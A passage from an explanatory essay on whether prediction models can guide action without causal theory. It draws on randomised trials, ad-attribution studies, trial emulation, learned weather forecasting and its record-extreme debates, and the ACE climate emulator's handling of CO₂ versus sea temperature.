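The most damaging reply is that an accurate program may not improve anyone's health, partly because doctors don't respond to a program's output as they would to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. This weakens the comparison with drugs, because trials of lithium measured the effect of giving it to patients, while a test on stored scans measures only how accurate a program's predictions are. An equivalent trial would randomly assign some patients to doctors who use the program and compare their health with that of the other patients. London's conditions come close to this. He wants developers to compare such programs with standard care in forward-looking trials that measure benefits to patients, and he wants doctors to use them only for the tasks tested. With those conditions, his argument holds up well.

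### What a randomised experiment shows

A randomised experiment needs no account of how a treatment works, because of the way it assigns the treatment. If a coin toss decides who receives a drug, receiving it reveals nothing about the patient's condition beforehand, including features that nobody has thought to measure. Seeing and doing then give the same answer:

P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | do(X = x))

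Suppose the imaginary hospital from the first section tosses a coin to decide whether each of its 1,000 patients gets the drug. On average, each group will contain 250 mild cases and 250 severe ones. The expected number of deaths is 10 + 100 = 110 out of 500 with the drug, or 22%, and 12.5 + 125 = 137.5 out of 500 without it, or 27.5%. The earlier correction for severity gave the same rates, but this time nobody had to record severity or even suspect that it mattered.

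The result applies to this hospital's mixture of patients. In a clinic where nine in ten patients have the mild form, the same drug would cut deaths from 9.5% to 7.6%, a gain of 1.9 percentage points instead of 5.5. A doctor there could predict this only by knowing that severity changes how much the drug helps, which can't be learned from the overall trial result. That result is even less useful for predicting the effects of other doses. People need vitamins in small amounts, and many expected very large doses to prevent disease. But researchers stopped one trial early because participants at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

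Experiments are also expensive when effects are small. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) notes that random groups drawn from 100,000 or more shoppers may still differ slightly by chance, which adds noise to the estimated effect of an advertisement. Larger control groups would reduce the noise, but advertisers would lose customers. Companies and hospitals already hold records of millions of people who saw an ad or took a drug outside any experiment, and using those records would be much cheaper.

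### Can enough records replace the experiment?

Facebook can directly test an ad campaign's effect by randomly splitting the advertiser's audience into a test group, which may see the ad, and a control group, which can't. Ads compete for space in an automatic auction. When the ad would have won a space on a control user's screen, Facebook shows the runner-up instead, so control users see what they would have seen without the campaign.

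Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 of these experiments, with a median of 7.4 million users. They set the control groups aside, to imitate an advertiser who had run no experiment, and compared the users in each test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. They corrected for differences between these users with more than 5,000 features, including age, number of friends, interests, recent purchases and Facebook's own estimate of how likely each user was to respond.

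They made the correction in two ways. In matching, a learned model estimates each user's probability of seeing the ad, and the analyst compares viewers and non-viewers with similar probabilities. In double machine learning, learned models predict who sees the ad and who responds, and the analyst looks for a relationship between the errors in the two sets of predictions. The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ad raised the response rate among people who saw it.

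| Response | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in about three quarters of the comparisons. For final steps, the median error was 57 percentage points, more than ten times the median effect. The method came closer to the truth than a raw comparison of viewers and non-viewers about four times in five, but its errors were still too large.

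The confounding came from how Facebook chooses who sees an ad. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online, and the auction favours users whom Facebook expects to respond. To correct for this selection, analysts would need detailed records of each auction, which Facebook doesn't keep because they would take up an immense amount of storage. Gordon and colleagues see this as more of a data problem than a model problem, and they doubt that advertisers with poorer data could do better. Having data on 7.9 billion combinations of user and experiment did not remove the confounding.

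Microsoft ran a fairer test, in which users' choices took the place of an auction. In December 2022 it switched on a new Windows feature for a random sample of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tried to recover the experimental results from data on the volunteers, who tended to use their computers more heavily than other people. They succeeded for a general measure of performance, but for the outcome the feature was designed to change, their best methods estimated a fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment.

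A standard check for hidden confounders did not expose the error, because the effect was too strong for a plausible hidden confounder to account for all of it. A better warning was that the recorded variables explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. Model quality also mattered: for the general measure, the worst-fitting learned models left the estimate no better than a raw comparison. Young and Dillon point out that people can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but usually have nothing to check a causal estimate against. An analyst with only the volunteers' data would have had one good estimate and one bad one, with little to show which was which.

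Medical researchers have done better with trial emulation. They write down the trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatments to compare and when to start counting outcomes, then apply that plan to existing records. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss) emulated 32 drug trials using insurance claims. The correlation between its estimates and the trials' results was 0.82, or 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design could be copied closely. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 emulations from 49 studies and found a correlation of 0.58, or 0.83 among the 62 close copies. In 59% of cases the estimate was within 20% of the trial's.

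Insurance claims probably did better than Facebook's 5,000 features partly because the questions were easier. In about seven of every ten pairs, the trial compared a treatment with another active one that the emulation could copy. Doctors may choose between two drugs for the same illness partly out of habit, while Facebook picks viewers who are likely to respond. Hindsight may also have helped, because the researchers ran all the emulations after the trial results were published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered plans. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 cases in which the study of routine records came out before the trial. Those studies, which used a mixture of designs, markedly overestimated treatment effects.

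Emulation is most persuasive when researchers first show that they can reproduce an existing trial and then apply the same plan to people whom the trial left out, such as pregnant women or patients with several diseases. Shirley Wang, who co-directs the project that emulated the 32 trials, described its attitude in Harvard Gazette's *real world answers for patients running out of time* (2026): "We love RCTs, but they can't answer all questions." (RCTs are randomised controlled trials.)

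Advertisers can also train a model on experiments. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes building random assignment into every campaign, so that results accumulate during normal business, and then fitting a model that predicts the effect of ads on individuals. The model would still contain no theory of why ads work, but its data would come from interventions.

Many advertisers show ads to the people most likely to buy instead of estimating how each person would respond to the ad. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) explains that collecting enough experimental data for those estimates can be impractical, and that earlier research found that people's likelihood of buying without the ad often correlates with the ad's effect on them. Targeting likely buyers may be good enough for deciding whom to show an ad first. But it doesn't reveal whether the ad is worth its price,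 and it wastes money when the most likely buyers would have bought anyway.

### Conditions for acting without a theory

Acting on an unexplained prediction is easiest to defend when conditions are stable. Google Flu Trends probably went wrong because Google's engineers changed the search engine, and nobody had a theory for working out which changes mattered. Without such a theory, the main protection is to keep comparing predictions with results.

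That protection requires fast feedback. A commuter knows by evening whether it rained, and after a year knows roughly how reliable the forecasts are. It takes a year to find out whether the joint-replacement model's predictions for a single group of patients were right. When judges use a model to decide whom to jail, nobody finds out whether its predictions about the jailed defendants were right.

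Errors should also do little harm compared with those of the best alternative. An advertiser who shows an ad to the wrong person loses very little and can tolerate millions of such mistakes while learning from them. A patient who waits in pain for a new hip because of a wrong prediction loses much more. London's point still applies, because refusing to use the model harms more patients if doctors make that mistake more often without it.

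Finally, the action should not change the outcome the model predicts. This condition makes the indirect effect zero, and a model's accuracy on past records can't establish that it holds. The commuter knows that umbrellas don't affect the weather. A hospital that uses a risk score to decide whom to treat can't assume that its decisions leave the predicted outcome unchanged, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that even an accurate model can do harm once doctors act on it.

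When an action changes the outcome, people can still act without a theory of why it works if a randomised experiment has tested that action on similar people. Doctors can justify prescribing lithium this way, although without a theory they need new evidence for each new dose and each new kind of patient.

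## How did learned models overtake physics-based weather forecasts?

Weather forecasting is better suited than medicine to acting on unexplained predictions, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right and the air obeys the same physical laws every year. Carbon dioxide slowly alters the climate, but its level barely changes during a two-week forecast. Meteorologists also have decades of records that cover the whole planet. If learned models can replace hand-built ones in any field, they should be able to in weather forecasting, and they now outperform physics-based models on most measures.

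### How a physics-based forecast works

Since the mid-twentieth century, meteorologists have forecast the weather by solving equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. Researchers usually compare new models with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km wide, stacked in 137 layers.

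The program first needs to know the state of the air in every box, but weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure it only in some places and with some error. A procedure called data assimilation fills the gaps by correcting the previous forecast with new observations. Suppose the previous forecast gave 20 °C for a town, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer there reads 22 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. The best combination weights each number by one over the square of its error:

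(20/2² + 22/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 21.6 °C

An operational system does this for the whole atmosphere at once, using the model's equations to infer the state of the air around each reading. Meteorologists call the result an analysis. The program starts from the analysis and moves forward a few minutes at a time, as in the calculation for the falling ball, until it reaches the day being forecast.

Many weather processes are smaller than a single box. A thundercloud may be narrower than 9 km, and the eddies that mix air near the ground can be a few metres across. Modellers therefore write formulas that estimate the combined effect of clouds and turbulence from the average conditions in the box. Theory doesn't supply some of the numbers in these formulas, so modellers tune them until the forecasts match observations. One such number in ECMWF's model sets how strongly the leaf pores of trees resist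 water loss, which affects evaporation and so the temperature near the ground. Haiden (2026) showed that retuning it improves temperature forecasts, by about 10% in one version of the model. So part of the accuracy of even a physics-based weather model comes from fitting, although it has far fewer adjustable numbers than a learned model.

Small errors in the starting state grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic, so ECMWF also runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting states. Meteorologists call the collection of forecasts an ensemble and each forecast a member. If 15 of the 50 members produce rain, the chance of rain is about 30%.

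### How a learned forecast works

Learned models learn how weather develops mainly from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made with a physics-based model. To make one, modellers run data assimilation over decades of old observations, using one fixed version of the model. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, has a grid spacing of about 31 km, and most developers train on its data from 1979 onward.

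GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, shows the scale of the task. It uses six quantities at 37 heights and five at the surface, or 227 numbers for each grid point (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). With about a million grid points, one snapshot of the atmosphere contains some 236 million numbers. Snapshots taken every six hours from 1979 to 2019 give about 60,000 examples.

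The model learns to predict each snapshot from the two before it. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the calculation as

next state = current state + f(current state, previous state)

Here f is a neural network with millions of parameters, and training reduces the average difference between the predicted snapshot and the one in ERA5. To forecast further ahead, the program uses its own prediction as the current state and runs again, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 rounds.

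Each round adds some error, which developers limit in different ways. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can reach 31 hours in three steps. FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses three networks, each covering five days of a 15-day forecast.

Developers don't write the laws of motion into these networks, but some add simple physical limits. ECMWF's learned model has layers that keep certain outputs within physically possible ranges, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that these limits substantially improved rain forecasts.

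### From 2022 to daily use

In 2022 several research groups showed that networks trained on ERA5 could match or beat physics-based forecasts on average error. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi appeared in journals in 2023. By 2024 ECMWF was running its own learned model four times a day alongside its physics-based one, according to *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024).

These models produced a single forecast. Learned ensembles followed at the end of 2024, with Google DeepMind's GenCast and an ensemble version of ECMWF's model. To train a network to produce a useful range of outcomes, ECMWF's developers used a measure called the continuous ranked probability score:

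score = average distance of the members from the outcome − half the average distance between members

Lower scores are better. Suppose one ensemble has members at 40 °C and 42 °C, and another has both members at 41 °C. If the actual temperature is 43 °C, the spread-out ensemble scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the other scores 2. If it is 41 °C, the spread-out ensemble scores 0.5 and the other scores 0. A network therefore gets its best average score by spreading its members as widely as the real uncertainty warrants. According to *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), the ensemble trained this way was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based one for most variables, high in the atmosphere and at the surface.

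ECMWF made its single learned forecast fully operational in February 2025 and its learned ensemble in July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned forecasts typically reduced error by 5–15% several days ahead. For rain, the improvement was equivalent to an extra half-day to a day of warning. The learned forecasts also made fewer large temperature errors, especially in calm winter weather, when physics-based approximations of the air near the ground work poorly. This suggests that they succeed partly because training can pick up regularities that the hand-written approximations miss.

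A learned model can also produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. Beucler and colleagues attribute the speed largely to longer time steps and to calculating only the variables that people want.

Physics-based models keep some advantages. ECMWF found that its learned ensemble was worse than its physics-based one at predicting temperature about 16 km up, though it improved other forecasts by up to 25%. Learned models predict the paths of tropical cyclones better but make the storms too weak. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026) steered the large-scale flow in ECMWF's physics-based model towards a learned forecast. This improved the predicted paths and kept the storms' strength close to what the physics-based model predicts on its own.

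Google's WeatherNext 3, which began running in 2026, issues a new 15-day forecast with 64 members every hour. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the newest version of ECMWF's learned ensemble from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 scored about 10% better on average for conditions above the surface over the first week of the forecast. Six summer weeks are a small sample, and the two scores used slightly different versions of the analysis. In a full-year test on 2024, WeatherNext 3 was about 5% better than WeatherNext 2, its predecessor from just over a year earlier, so it could forecast six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Forecasts had previously gained about one day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year.

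### Do learned models fail when records fall?

Average scores say little about rare events, and the deadliest weather is often weather that a place has never had before. Such conditions lie outside what a model saw there in training. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked up the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each place and calendar month. They then collected every case in 2020 that went beyond them, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (Neighbouring grid points often share a heatwave, so these are far from independent.)

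Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than the physics-based HRES at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their underestimates of record heat grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues inferred that learned models have a soft limit on their predictions near the most extreme value in their training data, a limit that physical equations do not have.

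Two teams replied in October 2026 that much of this pattern comes from how Zhang and colleagues made the comparison (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*; Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the record*). HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, whereas GraphCast learns by reducing squared error, which teaches it to predict an average. If 40 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, a forecast of 41 °C has a squared error of 1 either way, while a forecast of 42 °C has a squared error of 0 or 4, which averages 2. Pangu-Weather and FuXi learn by reducing absolute error instead, which teaches them to predict the median, the value that the temperature is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The median also smooths away extremes, and it equals the average when the possibilities are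 spread evenly around a central value, as in the next example.

In an example from Van Velthoven and colleagues, the forecast is centred on 41 °C with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. If this forecast is perfect, meaning that temperatures on such days really do vary this way, a model that predicts the average will predict 41 °C every time, and its errors will cancel out over all such days. But Zhang and colleagues kept only the days that broke the record. Dropping the cooler days raises the average temperature of the rest, while the forecast stays at 41 °C.

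| Days kept | Share of all such days | Average temperature on them | Shortfall of the 41 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 41.0 °C | none |
| Above 40 °C, a new record | 84% | 41.3 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Record broken by more than 1 °C | 50% | 41.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Record broken by more than 2 °C | 16% | 42.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Record broken by more than 3 °C | 2% | 43.4 °C | 2.4 °C |

The shortfall grows steadily with the margin, even though this forecast has no ceiling and is the best possible. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this happens for a forecast distribution of any shape. Averaging also explains why the learned models predicted too few records. If the forecast is centred on 39 °C with the same spread, 16% of such days break the record, but a model that always predicts 39 °C never forecasts a record.

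This argument shows that growing errors don't imply a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. A single simulation picked at random from the same range of possibilities would also average 41 °C, so it would fall short by the same amount on the selected days. HRES must have had some other advantage.

For temperature, a large part of that advantage came from the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues measured the main learned models' errors against ERA5 and those of HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of record heat, GraphCast's typical error was 1.4 °C and that of HRES was 2.3 °C when both were measured against ERA5. Measured against the operational analysis on the same records, GraphCast's error was still 1.4 °C, but that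 of HRES was 0.9 °C. Zhang and colleagues had already run a similar check with versions of the learned models for operational use, and HRES was more accurate there too.

For wind records, however, HRES had smaller errors whichever dataset was used to define the records or check the forecasts, so this part of the original finding stands. When checked against ERA5, the learned models did better than HRES only on a different set of cases, those in which both they and HRES had forecast a record.

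Biegert and colleagues tried another way to compare the models fairly. They used the same statistical procedure to turn every model's single forecasts into probabilities, then scored those probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings, including records. Because the procedure used the same 2020 data for fitting and scoring, the results show how much information the forecasts contain, and a forecaster working in real time might extract less.

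### Tests of forecasts that give probabilities

Both October papers also tested learned ensembles, which avoid the averaging problem. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 from WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction, because weather services usually correct raw forecasts before issuing them.

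The forecast chance of a record was evaluated with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 for no record. In the 41 °C example, the forecast probability is 0.84, so the score is 0.03 if the record falls and 0.71 if it doesn't. The average includes days without records, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses.

| Ensemble | Improvement in record score, 72 hours ahead | Records hotter than every member | Records that occurred for each one forecast, 72 hours ahead |
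|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physics-based ensemble missed many records because its members were too similar and too cool. During London's July 2022 heatwave, the temperature exceeded every member's forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. The statistical correction removed most of these misses but made the physics-based ensemble forecast too many records. It also closed much of the learned models' overall lead. Across all temperature forecasts 72 hours ahead, WeatherNext 2 beat the raw physics-based ensemble by 25%, while the correction alone improved that ensemble by 14%.

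Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year, with a coarser grid and forecasts up to ten days ahead. For the size and probability of heat records, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at two days, but only 2–10% better at ten. For wind records at two days, three of the four were 16–19% better, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. On the most extreme wind records at ten days, two of those three also fell slightly behind the physics-based ensemble.

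The results here also depended on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble predicted records better than the learned ones 72 hours ahead, but not 84 hours ahead. Measured against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which served as an independent check, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

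A model can score better on record-breaking weather without giving better forecasts of the records that happen. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records two days ahead came from days when no record fell, because it raised fewer false alarms. On days when a record did fall, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ones. A city that pays for every unnecessary heat warning would benefit from switching to WeatherNext 2, but a hospital that needs to know how hot the worst day will be might not.

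A local record also need not be new to the model. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London, but the training data for a global network include many examples from elsewhere. The tests therefore show that learned ensembles can forecast heat that is new to a place. They include very few more extreme cases, with only 28 heat records that beat the old one by twice the usual year-to-year variation. Zhang's team is now running its own test on learned ensembles, according to Physics World.

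### What learned forecasts still borrow from physics

ERA5 and the operational analyses come from physics-based models, so most learned models depend on physics-based models for their training data. They also depend on them in daily use, because a forecast has to start from an analysis. ECMWF trained the current version of its learned ensemble on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then on its operational analyses for 2018–2024. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in May 2026, Google extended the training data for WeatherNext 3 to the end of June to include the new analyses. Google also added experimental data that ECMWF had produced before the switch.

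Learned models can reproduce errors in their training data. ERA5 makes tropical cyclones too weak, which is one reason models trained on it do too. Beucler and colleagues report that in some models trained on reanalyses, tiny changes in today's conditions hardly grow, although in the real atmosphere they can lead to completely different weather two weeks later. Average scores don't reveal this flaw. A model with it may predict tomorrow's weather very well and still be wrong about how the weather would have developed from a slightly different start. The evidence is mixed, however, because Beucler and colleagues also cite studies in which learned models correctly identified the earlier conditions to which an extreme event was sensitive.

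Several groups are trying to remove the dependence on physics-based models, and WeatherNext 3 reduces it. It still starts from ECMWF's analysis, but it also uses satellite images that are at least five hours newer, and it learns to predict weather station readings. At stations left out of training, its short-range temperature forecasts were up to 40% better than those of the physics-based ensemble. But in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, the first results were badly biased. Rasp and colleagues corrected them by filling the gaps with values from ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts.

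Aardvark Weather, published in 2025 by a team led from the University of Cambridge, replaces the whole chain from observations to forecast with learned components. It needs no physics-based analysis to start a forecast, but its developers trained it on ERA5. *HealDA* (2026) describes a similar compromise, a network trained on ERA5 to turn observations into a starting state.

ECMWF's GraphDOP (2024) goes further by learning only from observations and predicting future observations, such as what a satellite will measure. *OCELOT* (2026) describes GraphDOP as the first system to do this for the whole globe, and extends the approach to short-range forecasts with another model. Even this approach depends on some physics, because, as Beucler and colleagues point out, observational products incorporate physical modelling.

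Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* that observation-only models are still significantly less accurate at global forecasting than operational physics-based systems, and that their grid cells are typically about 100 km wide. The researchers' own model, ObsCast, does better by forecasting a single region up to 18 hours ahead. Over the United States, it predicted wind and humidity near the ground better than the national weather agency's 3 km physics-based model, and its rain forecasts were more accurate for the first four to eight hours. When both models were checked against weather stations, the physics-based model was slightly better at predicting temperature beyond 14 hours. In longer forecasts, ObsCast's errors along the Canadian border were much larger than the physics-based model's, probably because it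 receives too little information about weather arriving from outside its region.

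## Can a learned climate model say what happens when carbon dioxide rises?

A climate projection estimates what the weather would be like over many years if people set the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) to some level x. In the notation of the first section, that is P(climate | do(CO₂ = x)). Beucler and colleagues stress that this differs from making a longer weather forecast, because the aim is not to predict the weather on a particular day in 2080. Many of the conditions being projected have never occurred, and some never will, such as today's climate without the increase in greenhouse gases.

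### One history, two causes

The historical record contains thousands of storms but only one slow response to greenhouse gases, during which CO₂ and sea temperature rose together.

CO₂ affects the air in two ways. It directly reduces the heat that escapes to space, which within weeks cools the stratosphere (the layer above most of the weather) and slightly reduces rainfall. It also warms the sea over years and decades, and a warmer sea heats and moistens the air above it. The historical record that a model is fitted to contains little evidence for telling these two effects apart.

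Suppose that in some imaginary records, every 1 °C of sea warming came with 100 extra parts per million (ppm) of CO₂, and the air warmed by 1 °C as well. Two formulas fit perfectly:

air warming = 1 × sea warming

air warming = 0.2 × sea warming + 0.008 × extra CO₂

If the sea warms by 4 °C while CO₂ stays constant, the first formula predicts that the air will warm by 4 °C and the second predicts 0.8 °C. No amount of extra data from the same history would show which is right.

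This matters partly because CO₂ and temperature may not always rise together in the same way. Beucler and colleagues give the example of geoengineering, which might cool the planet without removing the CO₂.

Adding CO₂ as an input can even make a learned climate model worse. Because the concentration rises steadily, the model can use it to tell the date and memorise when particular events happened, such as the large El Niños (periods of unusual warmth in the tropical Pacific). For this reason, *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight learned climate models, barred CO₂ as an input.

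### An emulator that did well in familiar climates

Many learned climate models are emulators, which reproduce the output of a slower mechanistic simulation. A simple kind, called pattern scaling, takes a simulation's map of local warming per degree of global warming and multiplies it by the amount of global warming. A place that warms by 1.5 °C per degree would warm by 3 °C if the world warmed by 2 °C. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, note that simple emulators can predict average temperatures quite accurately but produce statistics instead of weather and may not work for other scenarios.

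The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, works more like a full climate model. It simulates the global atmosphere in six-hour steps, on a grid of about 100 km with eight vertical layers. In the second version, ACE2, the user supplies the sea temperatures and the CO₂ level, and the network predicts how the atmosphere responds. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of the network on the ERA5 reanalysis and another on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

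The copy trained on ERA5 simulated 1940 to 2020 in one unbroken run and accounted for 93% of the variation in yearly global air temperature. It also reproduced how rainfall shifts during El Niño. Its training data included most of those years, but it did about as well in a decade left out of training. But the sea temperatures it was given already contain much of the warming, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues warned that its responses to separate changes in sea temperature and CO₂ were "not entirely realistic".

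When researchers warmed the sea by 4 °C everywhere and left CO₂ at its historical level, ACE2 predicted that the air over the oceans would warm only slightly and the land would cool. Physics-based models predict that the land warms more than the sea. In another test, researchers gave the version trained on SHiELD the real sea temperatures but held CO₂ at its 1979 level. It predicted only about 0.3 °C of warming between 1980 and 2020, so its training had linked to CO₂ much of the warming that came from the sea.

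### A sudden quadrupling

A separate version, ACE2-SOM, let the sea respond. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues connected the network to a slab ocean, which treats the upper sea as a single well-mixed layer:

ρ · C · h · dT/dt = F + Q

The left side is the product of the water's density, its heat capacity, the depth of the layer and the rate at which the layer's temperature changes. On the right, F is the net energy entering from the air and Q is the heat that currents bring. An extra 8 watts per square metre would warm a layer 50 m deep by about 1.3 °C in the first year. The water takes years to reach its final temperature because it stores so much heat.

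ACE2-SOM was trained on SHiELD simulations of settled climates with CO₂ at one, two and four times 363 ppm. It then accurately reproduced a climate at three times that level, which was not in its training data, including the rare extreme rainfall. But when the researchers abruptly quadrupled CO₂, the simulated atmosphere gained energy that had no source. The lower atmosphere reached its final, much warmer climate in about 90 days, while the sea was still cool. The stratosphere adjusted in less than 15 days, compared with about 60 in SHiELD.

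ACE's rainfall also dropped by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD. ACE has a built-in rule, based on a correct physical law, that balances the water entering and leaving the air. The predicted air moistened too quickly, so the rule cut the rain to keep the balance, which carried the moisture error into rainfall.

### Randomising carbon dioxide

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, trace these failures to the training data. Sea surface temperature and CO₂ rose together in the historical simulations, and high CO₂ always came with a hot sea in the simulations of settled climates, so ACE2-SOM was never trained on high CO₂ above cool water.

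Their remedy was to run SHiELD nine more times, for five years each after a short warm-up. In every run the sea warmed uniformly by 1 °C a year. The CO₂ level changed every 30 days according to

CO₂ = 2ⁿ × X₀

where the program drew n at random between −2 and 2. The level could therefore be anything from a quarter of the central value X₀ to four times that value. Three runs used 363 ppm as the centre, three used twice that and three used four times, so the highest possible level was 16 times 363 ppm. The formula uses powers of two because each doubling of CO₂ traps roughly the same amount of additional heat. Thirty days gives the stratosphere time to roughly settle after each change.

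These runs are a randomised experiment on a simulated planet. The CO₂ level in them is almost unrelated to how warm the sea is, just as a coin toss that assigns patients to treatment is unrelated to how ill they are.

Clark and colleagues then tested whether the random-CO₂ runs and a rule that conserves energy mattered. They trained a newer version of ACE on 90 simulated years, split equally between historical simulations, settled climates and random-CO₂ runs. For comparison, they trained another version that replaced the random-CO₂ runs with more data of the first two kinds, keeping the total at 90 years. They trained each version with and without the energy rule, and from two random starting points, which made eight models. They tested the models on combinations of sea temperature and CO₂ left out of training, and compared the results with SHiELD's.

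| Test | Earlier ACE versions | New version without random runs | New version with random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical sea, CO₂ fixed at 1979 level | Air near the ground warms only 0.3 °C | Reasonable near the ground, stratosphere too cold | Accurate in both |
| Sea 4 °C warmer | Land cools | Better, but still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22 °C |
| Warming sea, CO₂ redrawn every 30 days | Air near the ground follows CO₂ instead of the sea | Stratosphere jumps at each change | Accurate in both |
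| CO₂ quadruples at once | Lower atmosphere settles in about 90 days | Slower, but still too fast, and wrong after ten years | Follows SHiELD for ten years |

The energy rule mattered much less. Every six hours, it compares the energy that entered the atmosphere with the energy the atmosphere gained, and shifts the temperature everywhere by the same amount to close the gap. It made no consistent difference in the first two tests. After the sudden quadrupling, it helped to slow the false warming in the versions without random runs, but not enough. The versions with random runs approximately conserved energy even without the rule. A network can learn how much of a change came from CO₂ and how much from the sea when the two are varied separately, but not from correct energy totals alone.

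The successful version of ACE also reproduced an effect of clouds, although it has no cloud variables. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, SHiELD produces fewer clouds over most of the oceans, so less sunlight reflects back to space. ACE predicted the right change in reflected sunlight, in roughly the right places.

These successes don't show that the model can extrapolate, though. In the random runs, the sea ended up 5 °C warmer than it started, and CO₂ ranged from a quarter of 363 ppm to 16 times that level. Those ranges include both a sea 4 °C warmer than usual and a sudden quadrupling of CO₂. Clark and colleagues succeeded by widening the training data to cover the conditions they wanted to test.

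### The cost, and who paid it

The new version simulates about 775 years a day on a single graphics processor, and Clark and colleagues say learned climate models run roughly 100 times as fast as physics-based ones. Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2 runs about 130 times as fast as SHiELD at a comparable resolution and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year. Their speed comparison leaves out the computing needed to train the model and produce its training data. The saving is still large for anyone who needs thousands of simulated years, for instance to estimate how often a rare flood will happen.

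The emulator isn't yet dependable over very long runs. Clark and colleagues ran it for 1,000 years in each of four settled climates. Three runs were stable, but in the fourth, a disturbance in the stratosphere in year 506 led to 1.6 °C of global warming over about eight years, although the inputs hadn't changed.

All the data that separated the two causes came from a mechanistic model, because nobody can quadruple the real atmosphere's CO₂ for 30 days and then cut it to a quarter. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can generate data with any combination of conditions only when they are emulating a simulator. People also had to know enough about the climate to decide which two variables to separate. The new version has no inputs for methane, nitrous oxide or aerosols (fine particles that can cool or warm the air), though each of these can vary independently of CO₂. Its sea ice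 follows a fixed yearly cycle, and its slab ocean has no changing currents.

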